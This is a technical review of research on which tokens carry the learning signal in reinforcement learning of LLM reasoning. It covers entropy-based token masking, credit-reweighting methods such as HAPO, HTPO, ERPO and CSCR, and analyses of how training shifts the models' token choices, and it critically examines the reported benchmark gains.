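$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\left(A_j \lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k\rangle\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of tokens in the batch, A_k is the advantage of token k, and g_k is the gradient of its log-probability. The inner product ⟨g_j, g_k⟩ is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. The first term is the effect of the token's own update, and the sum adds the effects of the other tokens' updates. Each of these effects may be tiny, but a batch contains many tokens, so they can add up.

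Computing these inner products for the whole model would take too much compute, so Cheng and colleagues approximate them with the last layer alone. There the inner product splits into two factors. One measures how similar the model's internal activations are at the two positions, and was generally positive. The other is the inner product of the two score gradients. For two occurrences of the same token o, they write this second factor as

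$$\phi_{j,k} = \left(1-\pi_j(o)\right)\left(1-\pi_k(o)\right)$$

The factor is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the token had a probability of 0.2 at both positions, and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 if it had a probability of 0.99 at both. The argument for two different tokens is that the factor is usually close to zero, because each token is improbable where the model wrote the other. Coupling should therefore occur mainly between identical tokens that the model wrote with low confidence.

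The simplified formula leaves out the probability that the two positions give to the same alternatives. At two even forks between "So" and "But", the exact factor for two occurrences of "So" is 0.5, while the formula gives 0.25. For "So" at one fork and "But" at the other, the exact factor is −0.5. Different tokens can be coupled as strongly as identical ones, but in the opposite direction, if they are alternatives for the same place in the sentence. This is rare among randomly chosen pairs of tokens but likely among answers to the same question. A penalty on "But" in a failed answer then raises "So" in another answer, which is a second way of pooling evidence.

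### The masked-update test

To test the coupling, Cheng and colleagues ran the update once normally and once with a selected set of tokens removed from the loss, then compared a candidate token's log-probability after the two runs. If it was higher after the normal update, the removed tokens had boosted the candidate.

Removing random tokens revealed no consistent influence, with a boost for 50.2 per cent of candidates. The figure was 75.0 per cent when the removed tokens were identical to the candidate and the model had written them with low confidence. It was 66.4 per cent for sets that met only one of these conditions and 43.0 per cent for sets that met only the other. The results were nearly the same when only the last layer changed, at 50.6 per cent for random tokens and 74.1 per cent for tokens meeting both conditions.

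The coupling is real, but it doesn't determine every token's movement. The coupled tokens raised the log-probability by 0.031 on average, or about 3 per cent in probability.

The test used plain gradient descent with a large learning rate instead of Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Cheng and colleagues avoided Adam because it rescales each parameter's update, so its first step depends almost entirely on the sign of the gradient and would hide differences in size. The test is therefore better evidence about the gradient than about the exact size of the effect in a normal training run. The last-layer approximation is also loose for individual tokens. It predicted the direction of the full update for only about 70 per cent of them, compared with about half for guessing.

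### Cancellation between right and wrong answers

The cancellation hypothesis combines this coupling with the fact that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. In the earlier example, the three correct answers each have an advantage of +1.29 and the five wrong ones each have −0.77. For simplicity, suppose that every occurrence of a given word is coupled equally strongly to all occurrences of that word, including itself.

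- If an uncertain word occurs once in all eight answers, the pushes cancel, as with the shared opening word "Let" earlier.
- If it occurs in two correct answers and one wrong one, the total is 2 × 1.29 − 0.77, or about +1.8. The word becomes more likely everywhere, including in the wrong answer.
- If it occurs in one correct answer and three wrong ones, the total is 1.29 − 3 × 0.77, or about −1.0. The word becomes less likely everywhere, including in the correct answer.

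The last two cases are token flipping. A token's movement depends on the answers that contain similar tokens, not just its own.

Cheng and colleagues express the surviving push in any one direction as a sum over the answers in the group, which in simplified notation is

$$S = \sum_i A_i x_i = \sum_i A_i (x_i - \bar x)$$

Here A_i is the advantage of answer i, x_i measures how strongly that answer's gradient points in the chosen direction, and x̄ is the group's average of x_i. Subtracting x̄ doesn't change the result because the advantages sum to zero. The result is proportional to the covariance between being correct and containing the feature. Features equally common in correct and wrong answers cancel out, and features more common in correct answers are reinforced.

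Cancellation also shrinks the noise. If each answer's gradient has squared length L and every pair of gradients has the same positive inner product c, the update from a group of eight answers has squared length 8(L − c) instead of 8L. When c is half of L, the update's squared length is halved.

This is the effect the baseline was already meant to have, seen within a batch instead of on average, rather than a new learning rule. A covariance over eight answers is also weak evidence of causation, because the split may be due to chance and a word may accompany a good method without contributing to it. The hypothesis needs evidence that the surviving tokens are better, not only that some survive.

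### Do the surviving tokens have higher value?

Cheng and colleagues looked for that evidence by updating the same model on the same batch in two ways, once with all the answers and once with only the correct ones. Training on correct answers alone mostly boosted symbols, determiners and other formatting or template tokens, which are common in both correct and wrong answers. When wrong answers were included, a larger share of the total boost went to nouns, verbs and conjunctions. This fits the filter, although conjunctions may be as interchangeable as formatting tokens.

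Resampling gives more direct evidence. The researchers took equal numbers of boosted and suppressed tokens and sampled 256 continuations from just before each token and 256 from just after it. They then divided the difference in success rates by one minus the token's probability, because some continuations from before the token also begin with it. Boosted tokens consistently had a higher average value than suppressed ones, in both correct and wrong answers.

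The difference is small, on the order of thousandths in an experiment on batch size, or tenths of a percentage point of success probability. With 256 continuations on each side and a success probability of 0.5, one token's estimate has a standard error of 0.044, and the division makes it larger. Telling the two kinds of token apart requires averaging over thousands of them, so the filter improves the update slightly on average but doesn't reliably identify individual good tokens.

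The value gap grew with larger batches or more answers per question, as expected from pooling. It shrank, and sometimes became negative, when nearly all or nearly none of the answers were correct.

#### The gap peaks at intermediate entropy

The researchers also ranked the tokens by entropy and computed the gap between boosted and suppressed tokens among the most uncertain 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on. The gap was largest for about the top 40 per cent. Since each group includes the smaller ones, this implies that the tokens between the top 20 and the top 40 per cent had a larger gap than the top 20 per cent did. The most uncertain tokens receive the largest pushes, but those pushes separate good tokens from bad ones less well than the pushes on moderately uncertain tokens do.

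One likely reason is that many of the highest-entropy tokens are choices of wording, which carry no signal for the filter to detect. The decline beyond 40 per cent is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to confident tokens that barely move and so dilute the average. But dividing by one minus the probability also magnifies the sampling error, by a factor of 10 for a token with probability 0.9 and 100 for one with 0.99, so the estimates are least reliable for the most confident tokens.

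The result supports Wang and colleagues' view of confident tokens, since including those tokens weakens the signal. It does not show that their cut-off at the top fifth is better than others.

#### Keeping the answers together

If cancellation matters, breaking it should hurt training. Training software often splits a batch into random mini-batches and updates the model after each one, which can separate answers to the same question. Suppose two correct answers from the worked group land in a mini-batch without any of the wrong ones. Together they push up the probability of every token they contain, including formatting, with a combined advantage of +2.58. The wrong answers may push the other way in a later mini-batch, but the model will have changed by then.

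When Cheng and colleagues deliberately put correct and wrong answers into separate mini-batches, performance dropped substantially. They then tried two remedies: keeping all the answers to a question in one mini-batch, and waiting to update until both correct and wrong answers were well represented. The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary batches | Questions kept together | Balanced rewards | Both |
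|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain was in the model whose ordinary training run collapsed, so part of that gain comes from avoiding the collapse. On the 2025 AIME problems, the two Qwen3 models did slightly worse with both remedies than with ordinary batches. Balancing the rewards may also help because groups that are entirely correct or entirely wrong contribute nothing to GRPO, and the researchers had left out DAPO's filter for such groups to save compute. The scores are consistent with the cancellation hypothesis, but the measurements of token value test it more directly.

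### A different entropy, and a gradient spread across it

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, ranked tokens by attention entropy, which has a similar name but measures something else. When a model processes a position in the text, its attention mechanism assigns a weight to each visible position, which determines how much information the model takes from there. The weights add up to 1. Attention entropy is the entropy of these weights, averaged over the parallel attention units (heads) of one layer and divided by the logarithm of the number of visible positions:

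$$H^{\text{attn}}_t = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}}{\log N_t}$$

Here a_{t,j} is the weight on position j and N_t is the number of visible positions. Attention entropy is 0 if all the attention is on one position and 1 if it is spread equally over all visible positions. If 1,000 positions are visible and the model spreads its attention equally over ten of them, the attention entropy is log 10 / log 1,000, or one third. Token entropy describes how many next tokens are plausible, while attention entropy describes how much of the earlier text the model is using.

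Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.19) between token entropy and attention entropy across 97,995 tokens, so one accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Words such as "Wait", "Maybe" and "First" tended to combine high token entropy with low attention entropy, meaning the model had several ways to continue but drew on only a few earlier positions. "Divide" and "minus" were often predictable, but the model drew on many positions to produce them. Pieces of formulas, such as the codes for fractions and square roots, were often high in both kinds of entropy.

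Li and colleagues then compared the gradients from different groups of tokens with the full gradient from all tokens during training. The gradient from the fifth of tokens with the lowest attention entropy initially pointed in much the same direction as the full gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but diverged from it as training continued. The fifth with the highest attention entropy produced large gradients with unstable directions. A random fifth matched the full gradient best because it was a sample of the same mixture of tokens.

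They divided the tokens of each answer into ten equal groups by attention entropy. They measured each group's contribution as the length of its gradient's projection onto the full gradient, divided by the full gradient's length. Groups with high attention entropy often contributed more, especially in the early and middle stages of training, but the low and middle groups also contributed and became more prominent at other stages.

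"Useful" here means only that a group's gradient agrees with the full update. The ten groups' gradients add up to the full gradient, so their contributions add up to 1. A group contributes simply by being part of that total, even if its gradient is pure noise. Much of the gradient at a typical fork is noise, so a large contribution is weak evidence that the model learns anything from that group of tokens.

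Almost all of the gradient could come from positions with high token entropy and still be spread across the whole range of attention entropy. The two entropies are nearly unrelated, so each of the ten groups contains both confident and uncertain tokens.

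## Training on selected tokens only

Confident tokens contribute so little to the policy gradient that leaving them out should hardly change training. Wang and colleagues tested this by running DAPO on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens. As expected, their 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as it did with every token. Their 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did better, which the small gradients of confident tokens don't explain.

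### The masked objective

The objective is DAPO's with one extra factor:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o^i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}\left[H^i_t \ge \tau_\rho\right]\,\min\left(r^i_t A^i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r^i_t,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A^i\right)\right]$$

Here |o^i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and A^i is that answer's advantage. The ratio r is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and the clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.28. The added indicator equals 1 if the token's entropy is at least τ_ρ and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the fraction ρ, which is 20 per cent in the main runs, and τ_ρ is the entropy that separates that fraction of highest-entropy tokens in the current batch from the rest.

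Masking a token only removes its contribution to the gradient. The token stays in the answer and the model still processes it as context, so masking saves little computation. The remaining tokens don't gain weight, because the formula still divides by the total number of tokens.

The threshold applies to the whole batch, so answers can contribute very different shares of the trained tokens. If two answers have equal length, and 30 per cent of the tokens in one exceed the threshold but only 10 per cent in the other, the first supplies three quarters of their combined trained tokens. He et al. found that wrong answers contain more high-entropy tokens than right ones. The mask may therefore shift the update towards wrong answers as well as towards uncertain tokens, and an experiment that only switches the mask on or off can't separate the two effects.

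Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3 base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They trained on DAPO's set of about 17,000 mathematics questions, allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, and kept DAPO's recommended settings in both the masked and the unmasked runs. They then sampled 16 answers to every question in six mathematics benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), 500 MATH problems, Minerva, and OlympiadBench.

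### Results at three model sizes

| Model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | Gain | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | +4.1 | +7.7 | +11.0 | 5,849 → 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | +3.0 | +5.2 | +4.8 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.8 | 4,022 → 5,508 |

Wang and colleagues also varied the fraction of tokens they kept. The 8B model scored about the same with the top 10, 20 or 50 per cent. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10 per cent than with 20, and clearly worse with all tokens. The researchers conclude that the exact fraction matters little within a reasonable range. One would expect this if the 20 per cent threshold marks no natural boundary between forks and other tokens.

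Wang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment only on the 8B model, training it on the 80 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy. Its performance fell substantially, and they conclude that low-entropy tokens contribute minimally to reasoning. But removing the high-entropy tokens also removed most of the gradient, so the model would probably learn more slowly even if none of those tokens were real decisions. Training on a random 20 per cent of tokens, or on the 20 per cent with the largest gradients, would help to separate these explanations, but they describe neither run.

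The 32B model, trained only on mathematics, scored higher on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench when it had trained on the top 10 or 20 per cent of tokens by entropy than when it had trained on all of them. The scores fluctuated so much during training that the researchers smoothed the curves over ten points.

The second test used Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only about 1 per cent of the training questions and often repeated words. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it on 10,000 correct answers written by Qwen3-32B, then ran reinforcement learning on the remaining 7,398 questions. The masked run did better on AIME 2024 and again produced longer answers. Both runs scored low, and the researchers call this result less convincing than the Qwen ones. The experiment is also only a partial test of another model family, because the Llama model had just learned to imitate a Qwen model.

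### How far the gains depend on AIME

Each AIME exam has 30 problems, but the six-benchmark average gives it the same weight as sets with hundreds. At 32B, the two exams account for about three quarters of the average gain. He et al. list the sizes of the same six benchmarks in their own tests as 30, 30, 83, 500, 272 and 675 questions. If those sizes apply here, weighting every question equally gives a gain of about 1.9 points at 32B, 2.4 at 14B and 0.6 at 8B.

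Wang and colleagues report that the benefit increases with model size, based on the two AIME exams. On three of the other four benchmarks, the 14B model gained more from the mask than the 32B model did, so those results don't show a gain that keeps growing with size. The 32B model had less room to improve on some of them, since it already solved 94 per cent of the MATH problems without the mask.

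The AIME gains are too large to come from the random sampling of answers alone. With 16 answers to each of 30 problems, the standard error is at most 2.3 points for a score and 3.2 points for the difference between two scores. The 32B model's gain of 11 points on AIME 2025 is 53 more correct answers out of 480. However, those extra answers could come from only three or four problems that one model solved reliably and the other didn't, so another exam might show a quite different gain.

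Two training runs with identical settings also sample different answers and end with different models. Wang and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so their results don't show how much of a gain could be due to chance. They report that the mask made training more stable at 32B, so part of the gain may reflect problems in the unmasked run.

### Longer answers

The mask also lengthened the answers in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, so it may have helped partly by giving the models more room to check their work. The length limit also affected the scores. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training the masked 32B model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5 to 68.1. They report no unmasked run with the higher limit, so there is no unmasked score to compare with the 68.1.

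Length can't be the whole explanation, because the model whose answers grew least gained the most accuracy. Answers grew by 24 per cent at 32B and the average score rose by 4.1 points, compared with 61 per cent and 3.0 points at 14B, and 37 per cent and 0.5 points at 8B. Comparing the masked and unmasked models at the same average length would show how much of the gain remains.

### The exploration explanation

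Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask helps by preserving exploration, so that the model keeps trying different lines of reasoning. At all three sizes, average entropy over all tokens was higher when training used the top 20 per cent of tokens than when it used the top 10 per cent, the top 50 per cent or all of them. The gap opened early in training and lasted until performance began to level off.

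Part of this has a plausible explanation. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rewarding a token the model already considers likely lowers its entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one raises it. For example, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Increasing the likely token's probability to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.199, while increasing the unlikely token's to 0.15 raises it to 0.423. Leaving confident tokens out of the update removes many small pushes toward lower entropy.

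The 8B model is a problem for this explanation, because its entropy rose with the mask but its scores barely did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a smaller model lacks the capacity to benefit from more exploration, but they did not test this. Yao and colleagues also found that ordinary DAPO considerably increased the 8B base model's entropy without a corresponding gain in performance. Higher average entropy could also be a side effect of a change in style. If the model writes "wait" and similar words more often, its answers will be longer and have higher average entropy, whether or not it is exploring more useful ideas.

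### Other groups' tests of the mask

Two other groups have tested the mask as a baseline for their own methods. He and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a smaller model that writes long chains of reasoning. Yao and colleagues tested it on the Qwen3-8B base model, which Wang and colleagues had also used, and on the instruction-trained version.

| Model | DAPO, all tokens | DAPO, top 20% | Difference |
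|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.2 | 47.9 | +0.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.1 | 53.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 41.5 | 42.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B instruct | 65.0 | 64.9 | −0.1 |

The first two rows average six benchmarks and the last two average five. The mask made little difference in any of the four tests, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' own result at 8B. He and colleagues say that the mask beats GRPO, but in their 1.5B results it scored slightly lower, at 53.7 against 53.9. With the mask, that model's answers also grew by only about 3 per cent on MATH and 2 per cent on OlympiadBench.

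Yao and colleagues averaged scores over three random seeds. On AIME 2024, the spread was at most 0.65 points for both DAPO and the mask. That is about as much variation as one would expect from sampling new answers from the same trained model, so the spread may not include differences between training runs.

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues removed from the update only the least uncertain 0.6 per cent of tokens in correct answers to hard questions, and changed nothing else. The average score on the two AIME exams rose from 28.6 to 30.6. These tokens have almost no gradient, because the mean squared gradient at a position can't exceed its entropy, so removing them can't plausibly have produced the gain. The researchers also tried seven other fractions between 0.2 and 30 per cent, and all eight scores lay between 27.9 and 30.6, with an average of 28.9. Differences of a point or two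 on AIME therefore appear to arise by chance, at least in an 8B model.

By that standard, nobody has shown that the mask improves or harms models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The gains of about 5 points at 14B and 8 to 11 points at 32B are too large to come from this kind of chance variation, unless results vary much more between runs at those sizes. Neither He and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues tested a model larger than 8B, so the only evidence for those gains comes from Wang and colleagues' runs.

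Dropping four fifths of the tokens neither improves nor reduces performance, which means that models of this size can get the benefit of DAPO from the high-entropy tokens alone. They might still be able to learn something from the other tokens.

### Crossing uncertainty with right and wrong answers

He et al. compared the effects of different kinds of tokens by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one kind at a time. They sorted tokens into four groups, by whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the token's entropy was above or below the average for all answers to the question. About a quarter of tokens had high entropy. The training used GRPO with some of DAPO's modifications and without the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Each run lasted 120 steps with eight answers per question, and they averaged two runs per group.

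Progress on AIME 2024 was measured by average score and pass rate, using 32 sampled answers for each problem. The average score is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The pass rate is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32, so it depends on the variety of the answers as well as their accuracy.

| Tokens used for training | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens in right answers | Average score and pass rate kept improving |
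| Confident tokens in right answers | Needed about 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average score; pass rate 12% lower; entropy collapsed |
| Uncertain tokens in wrong answers | Levelled off 1.5 times faster than confident tokens in wrong answers, at a higher average score |
| Confident tokens in wrong answers | Some improvement, but slower and smaller |

Training only on confident tokens in correct answers raised the success rate on the training questions early on, but AIME performance improved slowly and soon stalled. The resulting model also gave less varied answers, and the base model solved more AIME problems when both had enough attempts at each one. Training only on uncertain tokens in wrong answers worked surprisingly well, and with many attempts per problem it came close to ordinary GRPO.

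The poor result for confident tokens in right answers probably overstates the harm they do in normal training. Normally, updates from wrong answers would lower the probability of routine tokens, such as word endings, and largely cancel the increases from right answers. Here, as in Cheng and colleagues' update on correct answers alone, nothing offset the increases, so the model became more certain of tokens it was already nearly certain to write.

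The contrast between the two kinds of token holds despite this objection, because the run on uncertain tokens in right answers was equally one-sided and kept improving. The contrast also fits the limit that a token's entropy places on its credit. But the confident tokens had much smaller gradients, and all four runs used the same learning rate. Smaller updates would therefore be expected to explain part of why training on confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps. The evidence also comes from 30 problems and two runs per combination, which is enough to show the larger differences but not small ones.

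### Adjusting the credit instead of removing it

Later methods keep all or nearly all of the tokens and give them different amounts of credit. He and colleagues turned their four-way analysis into hindsight-aware policy optimization (HAPO), which adjusts each token's advantage according to its entropy:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(A_i)\,C_{i,t}, \qquad C_{i,t} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{H_{i,t}-\mu_H}{\sigma_H},\ -\frac{|A_i|}{\varphi},\ \frac{|A_i|}{\varphi}\right)$$

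Here μ_H and σ_H are the mean and standard deviation of token entropy over all answers to the question. The fraction is how many standard deviations a token's entropy is above the mean, and the clip limits its size. The researchers set α to 0.2 and φ to 2.

Suppose one of the right answers from the earlier group of eight has an advantage of 1.29. For a token two standard deviations above the average, the clip reduces C from 2 to 1.29 / 2 = 0.645, so the new advantage is 1.29 + 0.2 × 0.645 = 1.42. A token half a standard deviation below the average gets 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.19. In a wrong answer, the most uncertain tokens get a larger penalty, −0.85 instead of −0.77.

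These settings change each advantage by at most 10 per cent (α/φ), so the tokens the model is most confident about keep at least 90 per cent of their credit, whereas the mask gives them none. HAPO still had the best average scores in He and colleagues' tests, with 48.6 on the 7B model and 57.0 on the 1.5B model, compared with 47.2 and 55.1 for DAPO.

HAPO's lead over the mask at 7B is fragile. He and colleagues tried α values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, which gave average scores of 48.0, 48.6, 47.3, 47.8, 47.1 and 47.6. Only the first two beat the mask's 47.9, and the scores vary irregularly with α, which suggests that much of the variation is chance. They made 0.2 the default because it scored best on the same benchmarks that the headline score comes from, which favours HAPO. Switching off the adjustment for one of the four kinds of token at a time lowered the average by 1.2 to 1.4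 points for the uncertain tokens and 0.5 to 0.9 for the confident ones. This order fits their theory, but these drops are about as large as the differences between values of α.

Answer length is again a possible confound. In the 1.5B model, HAPO's answers averaged 3,569 tokens on MATH and 7,353 on OlympiadBench, compared with 2,690 and 5,113 for DAPO. On MATH, the three most accurate methods also produced the three longest average answers. He and colleagues argue that their method's gains come mainly from redistributing credit, not from longer answers, and report that it trades off accuracy and length better than the alternatives on AIME 2024.

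#### Separate rules for easy and hard questions

Yao and colleagues' method, HTPO, also takes the difficulty of the question into account. A question counts as hard if the model gets more than half of its sampled answers wrong, so the group with three correct answers out of eight would be hard. Combining difficulty, correctness and entropy gives eight groups of tokens. Three of them keep DAPO's objective, and the others get these rules:

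- In right answers to hard questions, uncertain tokens still receive an upward push after their probability has risen past DAPO's clipping limit, and the least uncertain 0.6 per cent of tokens receive none.
- In wrong answers to any question, uncertain tokens still receive a downward push after their probability has fallen past the lower limit.
- In right answers to easy questions, the most uncertain 2 per cent of tokens receive no push, to discourage needlessly long reasoning.

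HTPO therefore doesn't favour uncertain tokens everywhere. On easy questions it gives less credit to some of the tokens that the mask would keep.

HTPO averaged 46.6 on the base model and 67.0 on the instruction-trained one, compared with 41.5 and 65.0 for DAPO. It also beat DAPO by one to two points on a programming benchmark and two tests of multi-step tasks in simulated environments. But two other methods achieved much of the gain on the base model without sorting tokens by entropy. GSPO, which clips according to how much the probability of the whole answer has changed, scored 45.3. SAPO, which replaces the hard clipping limit with a gradual one, scored 45.1. HTPO therefore led them by only 1.3 to 1.5 points.

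Yao and colleagues also tested the rules one at a time, measuring the average score on the two AIME exams. The rule for uncertain tokens in wrong answers to hard questions helped most, raising the score from 28.6 to 32.6. This gain is larger than the two points that chance seems able to produce, and it agrees with He and colleagues' finding that penalizing uncertain tokens in wrong answers works. The other rules each raised the score by about two points, no more than removing the nearly gradient-free tokens appeared to.

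#### Weighting by uncertainty and past change

*ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a token's entropy with how much more likely the token has become since training began. It turns entropy into a weight between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function so steep that it is almost a switch. A token with average entropy for its question gets a weight of 0.5. A token one standard deviation above the average gets 0.993, and one standard deviation below gets 0.007.

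The method then compares each token's change in log-probability with that of other tokens at a similar stage of the answers to the same question. An uncertain token whose log-probability has risen more than theirs gets extra credit in a right answer and extra blame in a wrong one. The method adds these adjustments to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so every token still receives some credit.

Yu and colleagues motivate the method with a perturbation experiment. They took 50 competition questions that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could reliably answer and randomly altered either the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy or the 5 per cent with the lowest. Altering the high-entropy tokens lowered accuracy significantly. In a larger test with 2,460 samples from MATH, it lowered accuracy by 35.2 per cent, while the model was robust to changes in low-entropy tokens. This shows that a model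 can recover from some changes more easily than others. A random change to a word ending looks like a typing error, which the model can read past, while a random change to a connective may produce a different but readable argument. The experiment doesn't show that the model's own plausible alternatives at those positions would have changed the outcome.

The training gains were small. The average over four benchmarks rose from 8.75 with GRPO to 9.31 with ERPO for a 1.5B model, from 12.17 to 14.10 for a 3B model and from 19.43 to 20.70 for a 7B model. The largest relative gains come from very few answers. The 3B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 5.21 to 7.08 per cent, which is 34 correct answers out of 480 instead of 25. ERPO's answers eventually became shorter than GRPO's, so favouring uncertain tokens doesn't always make answers longer, although the mask did.

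#### Less credit for replaceable words

He, Wu and Wang (2026), a different group from the one that developed HAPO, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about connectives in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*. They started from methods that give a model extra information, such as the correct answer, and train it towards the predictions it makes with that information. These methods assume that the change in each token's probability shows which tokens help to reach the answer.

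To test this, they took 400 answers to 100 mathematics questions and had the model recompute the probability of every token under two prompts. One described the solution as correct and brilliant, and the other called it wrong and terrible. If the changes reflected which tokens led to success, praise and criticism should have moved a token's probability in opposite directions. But for 82 to 85 per cent of tokens, the probability hardly changed under either prompt. Among the 8 to 10 per cent whose probability changed clearly under both, 91 to 96 per cent moved in the same direction both times.

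The tokens that responded most included "But", "So", "Let", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical operators barely changed. He, Wu and Wang interpret a strong response as a sign that a word is easy to replace rather than important to the answer. Their method, counterfactual sensitivity credit reallocation (CSCR), gives sensitive tokens less credit and scales up the rest to keep the total constant. For example, if 10 tokens in 100 lost half their credit, the total would fall to 95, and scaling would raise the credit of the other 90 by about 5 per cent. They report that CSCR consistently beat GRPO with the same number of updates, that a moderate reduction worked best, and that stronger reductions made training unstable.

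"Wait" is both a forking token that the mask keeps and a sensitive token whose credit CSCR reduces. The two results are compatible if the most uncertain tokens include both real choices and interchangeable wording. Discarding confident tokens would then lose little, and reducing the credit of interchangeable words would remove some noise from the update. Too large a reduction would also weaken the training signal for the real choices, which might explain why only moderate reductions helped. But a token's response to praise and criticism also doesn't measure its effect on the outcome. It can only show that the token's probability is easy to change.

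#### Methods that favour confident tokens

He and colleagues also describe a second group of methods, which prioritize low-entropy tokens to secure what the model already knows and prevent training from collapsing. They include work that uses lower entropy itself as a training signal. In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues adjust the advantages of whole low-entropy segments according to whether the answer was correct. The two groups may disagree partly because they have different goals, since a method can improve stability without identifying the tokens that decide an answer.

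The methods described above differ widely in which tokens they favour:

| Method | Tokens with more credit | Tokens with less credit | Average score against its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, 32B | None | The least uncertain 80%, reduced to zero | 70.7 against 66.6 (DAPO) |
| HAPO, 7B | Above-average entropy, by up to 10% | Below-average entropy, by up to 10% | 48.6 against 47.2 (DAPO) |
| HTPO, 8B base | Uncertain tokens in wrong answers and in right answers to hard questions | A few very confident tokens on hard questions, and very uncertain ones on easy questions | 46.6 against 41.5 (DAPO) |
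| ERPO, 7B | Uncertain tokens that have become more likely, if the answer is right | The same tokens, if the answer is wrong | 20.7 against 19.4 (GRPO) |
| CSCR | Tokens that barely respond to praise or criticism | Tokens that respond strongly | Reported as consistently better than GRPO |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the models, benchmarks and baselines differ. The baseline matters especially for ERPO and CSCR, whose developers compared them with GRPO. In Yao and colleagues' tests, DAPO beat GRPO by about three points on both models, more than ERPO's gain at any of its three model sizes.

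## What reinforcement learning changes in the model's choices

In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave both versions of a model the same partial answer and recorded which token each ranked most likely to come next. The two versions had the same top-ranked token in the great majority of cases.

### Where the two versions disagree

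*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each a base model and a publicly released version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The base model answered 500 MATH problems by greedy decoding, always writing the most likely token. At every position, the researchers recorded the token the trained model would have chosen after the same prefix.

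| Base model and training method | Trained model prefers another of the base model's top five tokens | Trained model prefers a token outside the top five | Average rank of that preferred token in the base model | Base entropy where they disagree, relative to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 8.3 times |
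| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 12.6 times |

The base model's most likely token ranks first, so whenever the trained model picks a different token, that token ranks second or lower. An average rank of 2.14 therefore means that the trained model's token was the base model's second most likely in at least 86 per cent of these cases. For an average of 2.39, the minimum is 61 per cent.

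Akgül and colleagues write that the trained models never preferred a token outside the base model's top five, but their table shows that the models did so at 0.01 to 0.12 per cent of positions, or roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the disagreements. In the PPO pair, a 1,000-token answer would contain about one such token, and one token can sometimes decide an answer.

Entropy is high at the disagreements partly because weak preferences are easier to reverse. Reversing a 60/40 preference requires changing the difference between two raw scores by 0.41, while reversing a 99/1 preference requires a change of 4.6. Even a small, untargeted change to the model would therefore reverse its preferences mainly where it was uncertain, as rounding errors did in Matteson's re-feeding test. The entropy ratio alone doesn't show that training singled out the decisions that matter.

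Reinforcement learning is more distinctive in how few of the model's choices it changes. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the whole next-token distribution moved in Qwen2.5-32B. The difference was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98 per cent in SimpleRL, a released model trained with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers, changed many more positions in the same base model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast. In its two example answers, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of only 14 or 15 tokens.

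### Inserting the trained model's tokens

Akgül and colleagues tested whether the few changed token choices explain the trained model's higher scores. They had each base model generate text greedily, but replaced its token with the trained model's most probable token wherever the two differed. With these replacements, the base model's accuracy equalled the trained model's in all four pairs, and they conclude that these few choices cause the entire gain.

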